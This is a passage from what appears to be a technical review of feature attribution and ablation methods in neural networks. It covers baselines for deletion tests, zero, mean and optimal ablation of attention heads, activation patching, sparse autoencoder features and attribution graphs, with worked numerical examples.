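| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |

Ignoring the softmax more than doubled the correlation on SST but made almost no difference on IMDB. When only some layers switched from AttnLRP's treatment to CP-LRP's, the gains were largest for the middle and later layers.

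Even the best correlation is only moderate, partly because masking a token changes the weights of the remaining tokens, while CP-LRP holds those weights fixed.

The last two columns give a reason not to treat leave-one-out as the correct answer. On IMDB, the gap for leave-one-out is about half that of either version of LRP. Long reviews often repeat a judgement in different words, so removing one word may change little, as with unit B. A method whose scores differ from leave-one-out may therefore be better at finding the words that matter together. You et al. suggest that correlated features may partly explain the smaller improvement on IMDB, and acknowledge that masking may give the model unfamiliar inputs.

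### Tests of attributions also need a baseline

A common way to test an attribution method is to remove features in order of their scores, which requires replacing them with something. For the deletion score, the test replaces the highest-scoring feature, then the top two, and so on, and adds up the outputs. A lower total is better, because a good ranking should make the output fall quickly. For the insertion score, the test starts with every feature replaced and restores the highest-scoring ones first, so a higher total is better.

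Suppose we test two rankings of the parents in y = 1 + 2x₁ + 3x₂, at x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 1. The child, y, starts at 12.

| Fill value | Deletion score, x₁ first | Deletion score, x₂ first | Better ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 4 + 1 = 5 | 9 + 1 = 10 | x₁ first |
| Averages (3, 0) | 10 + 7 = 17 | 9 + 7 = 16 | x₂ first |

Replacing input xᵢ with rᵢ lowers the output by Wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ), so the best ranking always comes from an attribution method that uses the same baseline as the test. For example, zero ablation gives the best ranking when the test replaces inputs with zero, and mean ablation does when the test replaces them with their average.

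Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, proved a result of this kind for linear models. If the test replaces features with zeros, the optimal methods include occlusion, gradient times input and integrated gradients, which all rank inputs by Wᵢxᵢ. If the test instead adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each feature, only the weights matter, and they conclude that the raw gradient is optimal. Their proof has the order backwards, since this noise raises each input by 0.5 on average and the output stays lowest when the features with the smallest weights go first. In the example, the deletion score would average 27.5 with x₁ first and 28 with x₂ first. Their main point still holds, because the ranking no longer depends on the inputs' values. Like blurring, adding noise doesn't fully remove a feature.

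They found the same instability in large networks. For ResNet-50, they computed deletion scores for more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 photographs, using fills that included zeros, average colours, noise and shuffled pixels. The ranking of the methods changed considerably with the fill. A vision transformer gave similarly unstable results.

Insertion ranked the methods more consistently for ResNet-50, but its score may mostly measure how quickly a method makes the image look normal again. The test starts from an image made entirely of fill, and on average 80% of the insertion score came from images that were unlike the training data, judging by the network's internal values. Most of the deletion score came from images closer to the training data.

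Picard and colleagues looked for a fill that removes information without producing strange images, and found that existing fills achieved one aim at the expense of the other. A generative model that paints in a plausible replacement doesn't solve the problem, because it can restore the information that was removed. If a classifier recognises a husky by the snow around it, the generator is likely to replace the snow with more snow.

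Their own solution is to search for an image that makes every input to the network's last linear layer zero, so that only that layer's biases produce the output. The pixels of this image are far from zero. The image differs from one network to another but is the same for every photograph, so using it as a fill is kernel-consistent. It gave a better trade-off than the other fills in their experiments. However, the search may not find the best image, and although the full image is meant to zero the last layer's inputs, replacing only part of a photograph with it may not be neutral.

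Attribution methods can be harder to compare when the test uses the same baseline as one of them, as in the evaluation of DeltaTrace. Liang and colleagues report that DeltaTrace had the best deletion score of seven methods on 10 of 13 retrieval and reasoning tasks with the language model Qwen3-8B. But the deletion test replaces words with the end-of-sequence token, which is also DeltaTrace's reference, so it may favour DeltaTrace just as filling with zeros favours zero ablation in a linear model. A separate test avoids this problem by measuring how much of the evidence marked in the prompt is among the highest-scoring words. On four tasks that involve following a chain of variable assignments, DeltaTrace found 88% of the evidence on average, compared with 77% for FlashTrace, an earlier method.

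The choice of baseline can also matter as much as the choice of attribution method. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared three versions of integrated gradients on 500 ImageNet photographs and a ResNet-18 in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*. The standard version follows a straight line from the baseline to the photograph. Guided integrated gradients first changes the pixels with the smallest gradients, and the new spectral version adds large structures before fine detail. The table gives the insertion score minus the deletion score, so higher is better.

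| Baseline | Standard | Guided | Spectral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.156 | 0.254 | 0.345 |
| Average of each colour channel | 0.272 | 0.332 | 0.325 |
| Blurred photograph | 0.304 | 0.288 | 0.314 |

Replacing zeros with a blurred photograph almost doubles the standard version's score and reduces the spectral version's lead over it from 0.19 to 0.01. With the average colours as the baseline, the guided version ranks first. In a linear layer, every path would give Wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ).

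These figures show that integrated gradients is sensitive to its baseline, but they don't show that a blurred baseline gives truer explanations. Picard and colleagues tested the same combination of insertion and deletion with ten fills and found that its ranking of attribution methods also depended on the fill. Scores computed against a blurred photograph measure only the effect of the detail that blurring removes.

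## Ablating heads, neurons and learned features in language models

To learn how a language model works, researchers often score its internal parts rather than the words in the prompt. They compare the model's results with and without a part, so they have to choose a baseline, just as they would when removing a pixel from an image. Zero has a clear meaning at the first step, because a transformer's parts add their results to a running sum, and a part set to zero adds nothing.

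### The residual stream

This running sum is the residual stream, and the model keeps a separate one for each token. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, describe it as a communication channel that the whole model shares. The model first writes the token's embedding into it. Each layer then has several attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens, and an MLP block, which processes each token separately. Every head and every block reads the stream, computes a vector and adds it back. Apart from a few constant biases, the stream after the last layer is

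s = e + h₁ + h₂ + … + m₁ + m₂ + …

where e is the embedding, each h is a head's output and each m is an MLP block's output. An MLP block consists of linear layers with an activation function between them, and its hidden units are the model's neurons. A neuron with activation a and outgoing weights d adds the vector a·d to the stream, so each m is itself a sum with one term per neuron.

Replacing h₁ with zeros removes one term. It normally also changes the terms from later heads and blocks, which are computed from the altered stream, unless we hold them fixed. Suppose one head adds 2 to the logit of the correct word, and a later head adds 3 because of the first head's output. If the later head is recomputed, zeroing the first lowers the logit by 5, although the first head's own term is only 2.

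The simplest child to study is a linear readout, a weighted sum of the numbers in the final stream. One example is the logit of a possible next word, if we hold the final normalisation fixed.

### The average and the deviation

A head's output on an input x has two parts:

h(x) = h̄ + (h(x) − h̄)

The average, h̄, is the same for every input, but the deviation in brackets varies. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. Resample ablation replaces the head's output with its output on another, randomly chosen input, so it keeps the average and changes only the deviation.

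Suppose a head adds 5, 6 and 7 to a readout on three equally common prompts, respectively. The table shows the head's score on the prompt where it adds 7, and the average squared change in the readout over all prompts and draws.

| Replacement | Left in the sum | Score where the head adds 7 | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 7 | 36.7 |
| Average | 6 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Random draw | 5, 6 or 7 | 2, 1 or 0 | 1.3 |

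In a linear readout, mean ablation always produces an average squared change equal to the variance of the head's contribution, and resampling produces twice that. Zero ablation produces the variance plus the square of the average contribution, which is why the constant 6 dominates the first row.

As with pruning a connection, zero is the right choice for an engineer who plans to delete the head. Zero ablation also needs no dataset. But Li and Subramani point out that we have no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component. A head that adds about 6 on every prompt acts much like a bias, and the later layers were trained with it present. Removing the 6 can disrupt those layers even though it carries no information about the prompt.

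Mean ablation leaves the 6 in place, but the average depends on which prompts the researcher uses. If every prompt is a sum, a head's average output may itself indicate that the task is arithmetic. If the head's role is to supply that information, ablating it will seem to have no effect. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) accordingly describes a fully mean-ablated model as still having information about the task, but not about the specific input.

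The average can also be a value that the head never produces. Suppose a head writes 0 or 10 equally often, and a later unit computes |h − 5|. The unit outputs 5 on every prompt, whichever value the head writes. Setting the head to its average of 5 changes the output to 0, which makes the head look important, while setting it to 0 correctly leaves the output at 5 on every prompt.

Resampling always uses a value that the head actually produces. But that value comes from another prompt and may push the model toward that prompt's answer, which can do more harm than having no information.

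Averaging mean-ablation scores can also hide a component's effect. In the table's example, the scores on the three prompts are −1, 0 and 1, so their average is 0. The average is 0 for every component in a linear readout if the same prompts are used to compute both the mean output and the scores. Researchers therefore need to look at the size of the changes on individual prompts, or at the model's loss, rather than at the average change.

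### The optimal constant

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, propose replacing a component's output with the constant that does the least damage:

a* = argminₐ E[L(M(X; a), M(X))]

Here M(X) is the full model's prediction on a prompt X, and M(X; a) is its prediction when the component's output is fixed at a. The loss L measures how far apart the two predictions are, and E averages it over the prompts for a task. The component's importance is the smallest average loss over all constants a, which Li and Janson call the ablation loss gap.

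They argue that a replacement can do damage in two ways. Deletion removes information about the prompt that the model needs. Spoofing inserts misleading information, which makes the model treat the prompt as a different one or puts the model in a state that never occurred in training. Any replacement that is independent of the prompt deletes all of the component's information, so they attribute any damage beyond the minimum to spoofing.

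No such replacement can have a smaller gap than the optimal constant. A random replacement is a mixture of constants, so its expected loss is an average of the losses for those constants, which cannot be lower than the smallest of them. This argument covers zero, mean and resample ablation.

In a linear readout with a squared loss, the optimal constant is the average, which is 6 in the first example. For the unit that computes |h − 5|, the optimal constant is 0 or 10, and the gap is zero. A real model has no such simple solution, so Li and Janson start from the average and adjust the constant by gradient descent.

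They compared the methods on GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads, using a task called indirect object identification. For example, if Mary and John go to a shop and Mary gives something away, the model should name John as the recipient. One method was counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's output with its output on the same sentence with random new names.

| Replacement | Optimal gap as a share of this gap, for the median component | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
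|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Average | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Random draw | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, zero ablation did nine times as much damage as using the optimal constant. If Li and Janson are right about spoofing, about 89% of the damage from zeroing that component came from the replacement value rather than from missing information.

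Counterfactual ablation is not a ground truth, so the high correlation with it is weaker support than it looks. Its replacement depends on the original sentence and, as Li and Janson note, may reveal useful information about that sentence.

Ablating with the optimal constant can also miss part of what a head contributes. A head that writes the same vector on every prompt has a gap of zero even if deleting it would ruin the model, because the best constant is that vector. And since the constant is fitted to a task, it can help the model perform that task. If the correct answer were "John" in every prompt, a suitable constant could supply "John". The method still passes this report's kernel-consistency test, because the constant is the same for every prompt.

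### Patching compared with ablation

Counterfactual ablation, a form of activation patching, replaces a component's output on one input with its output on a second, chosen input. Marks and colleagues use the inputs "The teacher" and "The teachers". They patch a component and measure the change in the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is", which shows how much the component affects the choice between the two verbs.

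For a linear readout with weights w, let h be the component's output on the first input and h′ its output on the second. The scores are

- Patching: w·(h − h′)
- Zero ablation: w·h

Patching changes the readout by the difference between a component's contributions on the two inputs, while zero ablation removes its whole contribution on the first. The two scores therefore differ by exactly w·h′, the component's contribution on the second input. If a head contributes 7 on the first input and 6 on the second, patching gives it a score of 1 and zero ablation gives it 7.

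A component can therefore be essential and still score 0 under patching. For example, a head that signals that a verb comes next might write the same vector after "The teacher" and "The teachers". Removing the head would make both predictions worse, but swapping its outputs between the two inputs would change nothing. Patching filters out everything the two inputs share, which helps a researcher who wants to know how the model tells singular from plural but hinders one who wants to know everything the model needs to produce a verb.

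With a random partner, patching becomes resample ablation. With a partner chosen to match the input, its score isn't kernel-consistent.

Patching thousands of components separately takes thousands of runs. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by multiplying each component's change in output by the gradient of the metric. The estimate is exact for a linear readout. Marks and colleagues found it accurate for most of the language model units they studied but too low for some in the earliest layers, so they used integrated gradients instead.

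The choice of approximation can greatly affect which components are selected. Li and Subramani used two methods to find circuits, the sets of components responsible for a task. EAP-IG uses integrated gradients, and RelP replaces the gradient with a signal based on layer-wise relevance propagation. On average, only 23% of the heads and MLP blocks that either method chose for a task were in both circuits. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped more, at 56%.

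### Where to make the edit

Most software joins the outputs of a layer's heads into a single list, and a linear layer called the output projection turns this list into the vector that is added to the stream. This vector is still a sum with one term per head, because each head has its own columns in the projection's weight matrix, but the heads' outputs are separate only before the projection.

Suppose two heads output one number each, z₁ = 2 and z₂ = 1. The projection computes z₁ + 2z₂ for the first channel of the stream and 3z₁ − z₂ for the second.

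| Edit | First channel | Second channel |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 5 |
| Set z₁ to zero before the projection | 2 | −1 |
| Set the first channel to zero after the projection | 0 | 5 |

The middle row removes the first head. The last row leaves the 6 that the first head adds to the second channel and removes the 2 that the second head adds to the first channel, so it isolates neither head.

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found this mistake while checking existing code and measured its effect on GPT-2 small. In the copying task, the input was four random words followed by the first three again, and the model had to predict the fourth. Huang scored each of the 144 heads by how much zeroing it lowered the log-probability of the correct word.

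Scores from the faulty and corrected edits had a correlation of 0.057, and their top-five lists shared no heads. In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of the model, the correlation was 0.001 and the lists again shared none. Huang's code now includes tests that the edit zeroes only the requested head's slice before the projection, and that removing the edit restores the original output.

Ablations also differ in how many later components they directly affect. Zeroing a head's output removes it from the input to every later component that reads the residual stream. When Li and Janson search for circuits, they instead replace the output in the input to only one later component, and the others still receive the original. This cuts a single connection, as does deleting one slice of a convolution's weights.

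### Matched controls

A correct edit still doesn't show that a head has a special role, because zeroing almost any part of a model can do some damage. Huang therefore split the 200 copying examples in half, chose the five heads with the largest effects on one half and measured their effects on the other. For comparison, Huang drew 1,000 random sets of five heads, and another 1,000 sets with the same number of heads from each layer as the chosen five.

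| Heads | Average fall in log-probability |
|---|---|
| Chosen five | 0.412 |
| Random sets | 0.029 |
| Sets from the same layers | 0.051 |

A fall of 0.412 cuts the probability of the correct word by about a third. No random set had as large an effect. The ranking of all 144 heads was nearly the same in both halves of the data, with a rank correlation of 0.974.

The evidence that these heads specialise in copying is much weaker. Huang subtracted each head's effect on a set of addition questions from its effect on copying. The difference was 0.139 for the chosen heads and 0.011 for random ones, but 7.8% of random sets had a difference at least as large as the chosen heads did. In a larger run with 500 examples per task, the chosen heads' difference shrank to 0.056, and the share of random sets that matched or exceeded it rose to 27.4%. The heads in DistilGPT2 did pass this test, with a difference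 of 0.492.

Huang used log-probability because accuracy would have hidden much of this. GPT-2 small copied correctly 99.5% of the time and got every addition question wrong. Ablating a head could therefore make the correct answer much less probable in copying without changing the model's answers, and no ablation could lower its accuracy at addition.

*Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) shows why the comparison group matters. The paper reports the effects of zeroing groups of about five to ten heads in language models trained to reason step by step. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, zeroing heads linked to reasoning lowered accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition from 30.0% to 26.6%. The drop alone doesn't show that these heads have a special role, because zeroing heads linked to trivia questions lowered accuracy to zero. In a related model with 7 billion parameters, zeroing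 the reasoning heads raised accuracy from 40.0% to 53.3%.

### Comparing zero and mean ablation

Zero and mean ablation can still lead to the same conclusion. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the heads that Llama-3.1-8B needs for mathematics. Their method resembles LIME, but it zeroes random groups of heads instead of blanking image regions, then measures the model's accuracy. They then removed the five highest-scoring heads out of 1,024. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

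| Test | Zero | Average |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems | −40.6 | −36.3 |
| Arithmetic | −60.2 | −55.4 |
| General language tests | −1.0 | −1.0 |

The differences between the two columns are small compared with the variation between runs, where standard deviations were 4 to 9 points on the mathematics tests. Zeroing five random heads lowered accuracy on GSM8K by about 6 points but barely changed it on Arithmetic.

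This agreement suggests that the model mainly loses information that varies between prompts. However, the search used zero ablation, and a search with mean ablation might have chosen other heads. The comparison also leaves out the heads for which the constant part of the output might matter most. Bair and colleagues found a few "universal" heads that many tasks need. Zeroing one of them cut accuracy on GSM8K from 78.5% to about 1%, and the model often repeated a single sentence. Mean ablation could show whether later layers depend on that head's usual output or on how it changes with the prompt.

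Li and Subramani compared the two methods more broadly, on six tasks and five models of up to 4 billion parameters. They zeroed each task's circuit and measured accuracy on every task, then repeated the experiment with averages from altered prompts in place of zeros. For circuits made of heads and MLP blocks, the drops in accuracy under the two methods correlated at 0.97. For circuits made of individual neurons, the correlation was 0.86 or 0.80, depending on how they found the circuit.

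The main conclusions held whether removed components were replaced with zeros or with averages. Removing the circuit of heads and blocks that EAP-IG found for a task hurt that task only slightly more than removing another task's circuit did. The extra damage was 0.7 percentage points with zeros and 1.6 with averages. Neuron circuits were much more specific to their tasks, with extra damage of 29.4 points with zeros and 36.1 with averages.

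These experiments removed whole groups of components and measured accuracy, so zeroing and averaging can still disagree about the effect of one head on one internal quantity. In a case from May 2026, zeroing a head in one layer of Gemma-2-2B cut the activation of a learned repeated-text feature by 57%, whereas replacing the head's output with its average raised the activation by 7%. One would conclude from the first result that the head drives the feature, and from the second that it does not.

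The second conclusion doesn't follow either. Because the average came from the same prompts as the measurement, the average change in a linear readout would be exactly zero for any head. The fall of 57% suggests that the head's usual output helps keep the feature active on these prompts. To find out whether the head also controls when the feature is active, one would need the changes on individual prompts. These percentages come from one head and one feature in one model, so they may not be typical.

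### Sparse autoencoder features

The feature in that case came from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a model's internal values in terms of units that are often easier to interpret than neurons. In the notation of Marks and colleagues, it splits a vector x from the model into

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

Each v is a fixed direction of length 1. Each f is the activation of one feature on this input, and is zero or positive. The bias b is the same for every input, and ε is the error, the part of x that the autoencoder does not reproduce. Training keeps the error small while leaving most features at zero on any given input.

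Zero is a learned feature's usual value and means that the feature is inactive, which isn't true of zero for a head's output. As with a ReLU unit, we can't move this zero by adjusting a bias. The autoencoder also represents what all inputs share in a separate bias, so ablating a feature doesn't remove that part.

To ablate a feature, we subtract its term. Suppose two features have activations of 3 and 2 and directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the bias is (1, 1) and the error is (0.2, −0.1). Then

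x = 3·(1, 0) + 2·(0.6, 0.8) + (1, 1) + (0.2, −0.1) = (5.4, 2.5)

Ablating the second feature subtracts (1.2, 1.6) and leaves (4.2, 0.9). Removing everything along the second feature's direction would subtract more, because the component of x in that direction is 5.4·0.6 + 2.5·0.8 = 5.24, and the feature accounts for only 2 of it. The rest comes from the first feature, the bias and the error, which also have components in that direction.

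The error should stay in the sum. Passing on the autoencoder's reconstruction without it gives (4.0, 1.0), which mixes the effect of the feature with that of the autoencoder's mistakes. Li and Subramani avoid this by calculating the error on the original input and holding it fixed, so the model behaves normally until they ablate something. In Gemma-2-2B, the error made up 6% of the variance at the first layer they measured and 53% at a later one.

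Individual features are often inactive, but a particular combination of features may rarely be inactive together. Li and Subramani found 256 features that were important in at least half of their indirect-object prompts. Ablating all of them left the model's accuracy at 100%. When they ablated the top tenth of features for each prompt, the log-probability of the correct name fell by 12 to 20. They conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template and that the features identifying the name vary between prompts.

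Feature circuits can be much smaller than neuron circuits. In experiments on matching verbs to their subjects, Marks and colleagues kept a circuit and mean-ablated everything else in the later two-thirds of the model. In Pythia-70M, about 100 features and error terms explained most of the model's performance, while explaining half of it required around 1,500 neurons. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is unfair, because each error term counts as one unit but contains many numbers. Removing the error terms from the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

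### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows how features contribute to one another on a single prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed the version described here in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). Their features come from a cross-layer transcoder, which learns to reproduce the outputs of a model's MLP blocks rather than the residual stream. Each feature reads from the stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and every later one.

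They build the graph as follows:

1. Run the original model on the prompt. Record its attention weights, the denominators in its normalisation layers and the features' activations.
2. Replace each MLP block with the sum of the features' contributions. Add an error term for the difference from the block's true output.
3. Hold the attention weights, denominators and error terms at their recorded values.
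4. For each pair of features, multiply the activation of the earlier one by the total weight of all the direct paths to the later one. The product is the edge between them.

With these parts frozen, every step between two features is linear. Attention becomes a sum with fixed weights, normalisation multiplies by a fixed number and the residual stream adds its inputs. A feature's input is therefore a weighted sum of the earlier features' activations, the token embeddings and the error terms. Each edge is one term of this sum, so the incoming edges add up exactly to the feature's input. Each term has the same form, Wx, as an input's attribution in a linear layer with a baseline of zero.

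An edge gives the exact change in a feature's input when an earlier feature is ablated, but not necessarily the change in its activation. Suppose a feature receives an edge of 4 × 0.5 = 2 from an earlier feature, 1 from a token embedding and −0.5 from an error term, so its input is 2.5. The transcoder's activation function, JumpReLU, sets inputs below a threshold to zero and leaves larger ones unchanged. With a threshold of 1, the feature's activation is also 2.5. Ablating the earlier feature lowers the input by 2, the value of the edge, to 0.5. This is below the threshold, so the activation drops by 2.5, to zero.

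On the prompt under study, the frozen model reproduces the original's activations and outputs exactly because the error terms correct every mistake, so the match is little evidence of the transcoder's quality. A better test is to run the transcoder in place of the MLP blocks without error terms or frozen values. In an 18-layer model, the largest transcoder then gave the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test set included only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence.

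The graph also doesn't show where an error term comes from, since error terms have no incoming edges. If a large edge into a feature starts at an error term, that influence can't be traced back any further.

Like the vision methods that freeze the softmax weights, the graph treats attention weights as fixed, so it leaves out how a token changes them. Ameisen and colleagues give an example in which the prompt contains the fictional name "National Digital Analytics Group" and the first letter of its acronym, N, and the model correctly adds "DAG". In the graph, the word "National" has very little influence on the answer. They suggest that its main effect may be on the attention weights. Ablating the word in the original model would let those weights change and could give it a much higher score. Like scores from a frozen normalisation scale, the graph's edges are not kernel-consistent.

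Ameisen and colleagues therefore check their graphs by changing a feature's activation in the original model and seeing whether other features and the output respond as the edges predict. The results generally agree with the graphs in direction and pattern, with some deviations.
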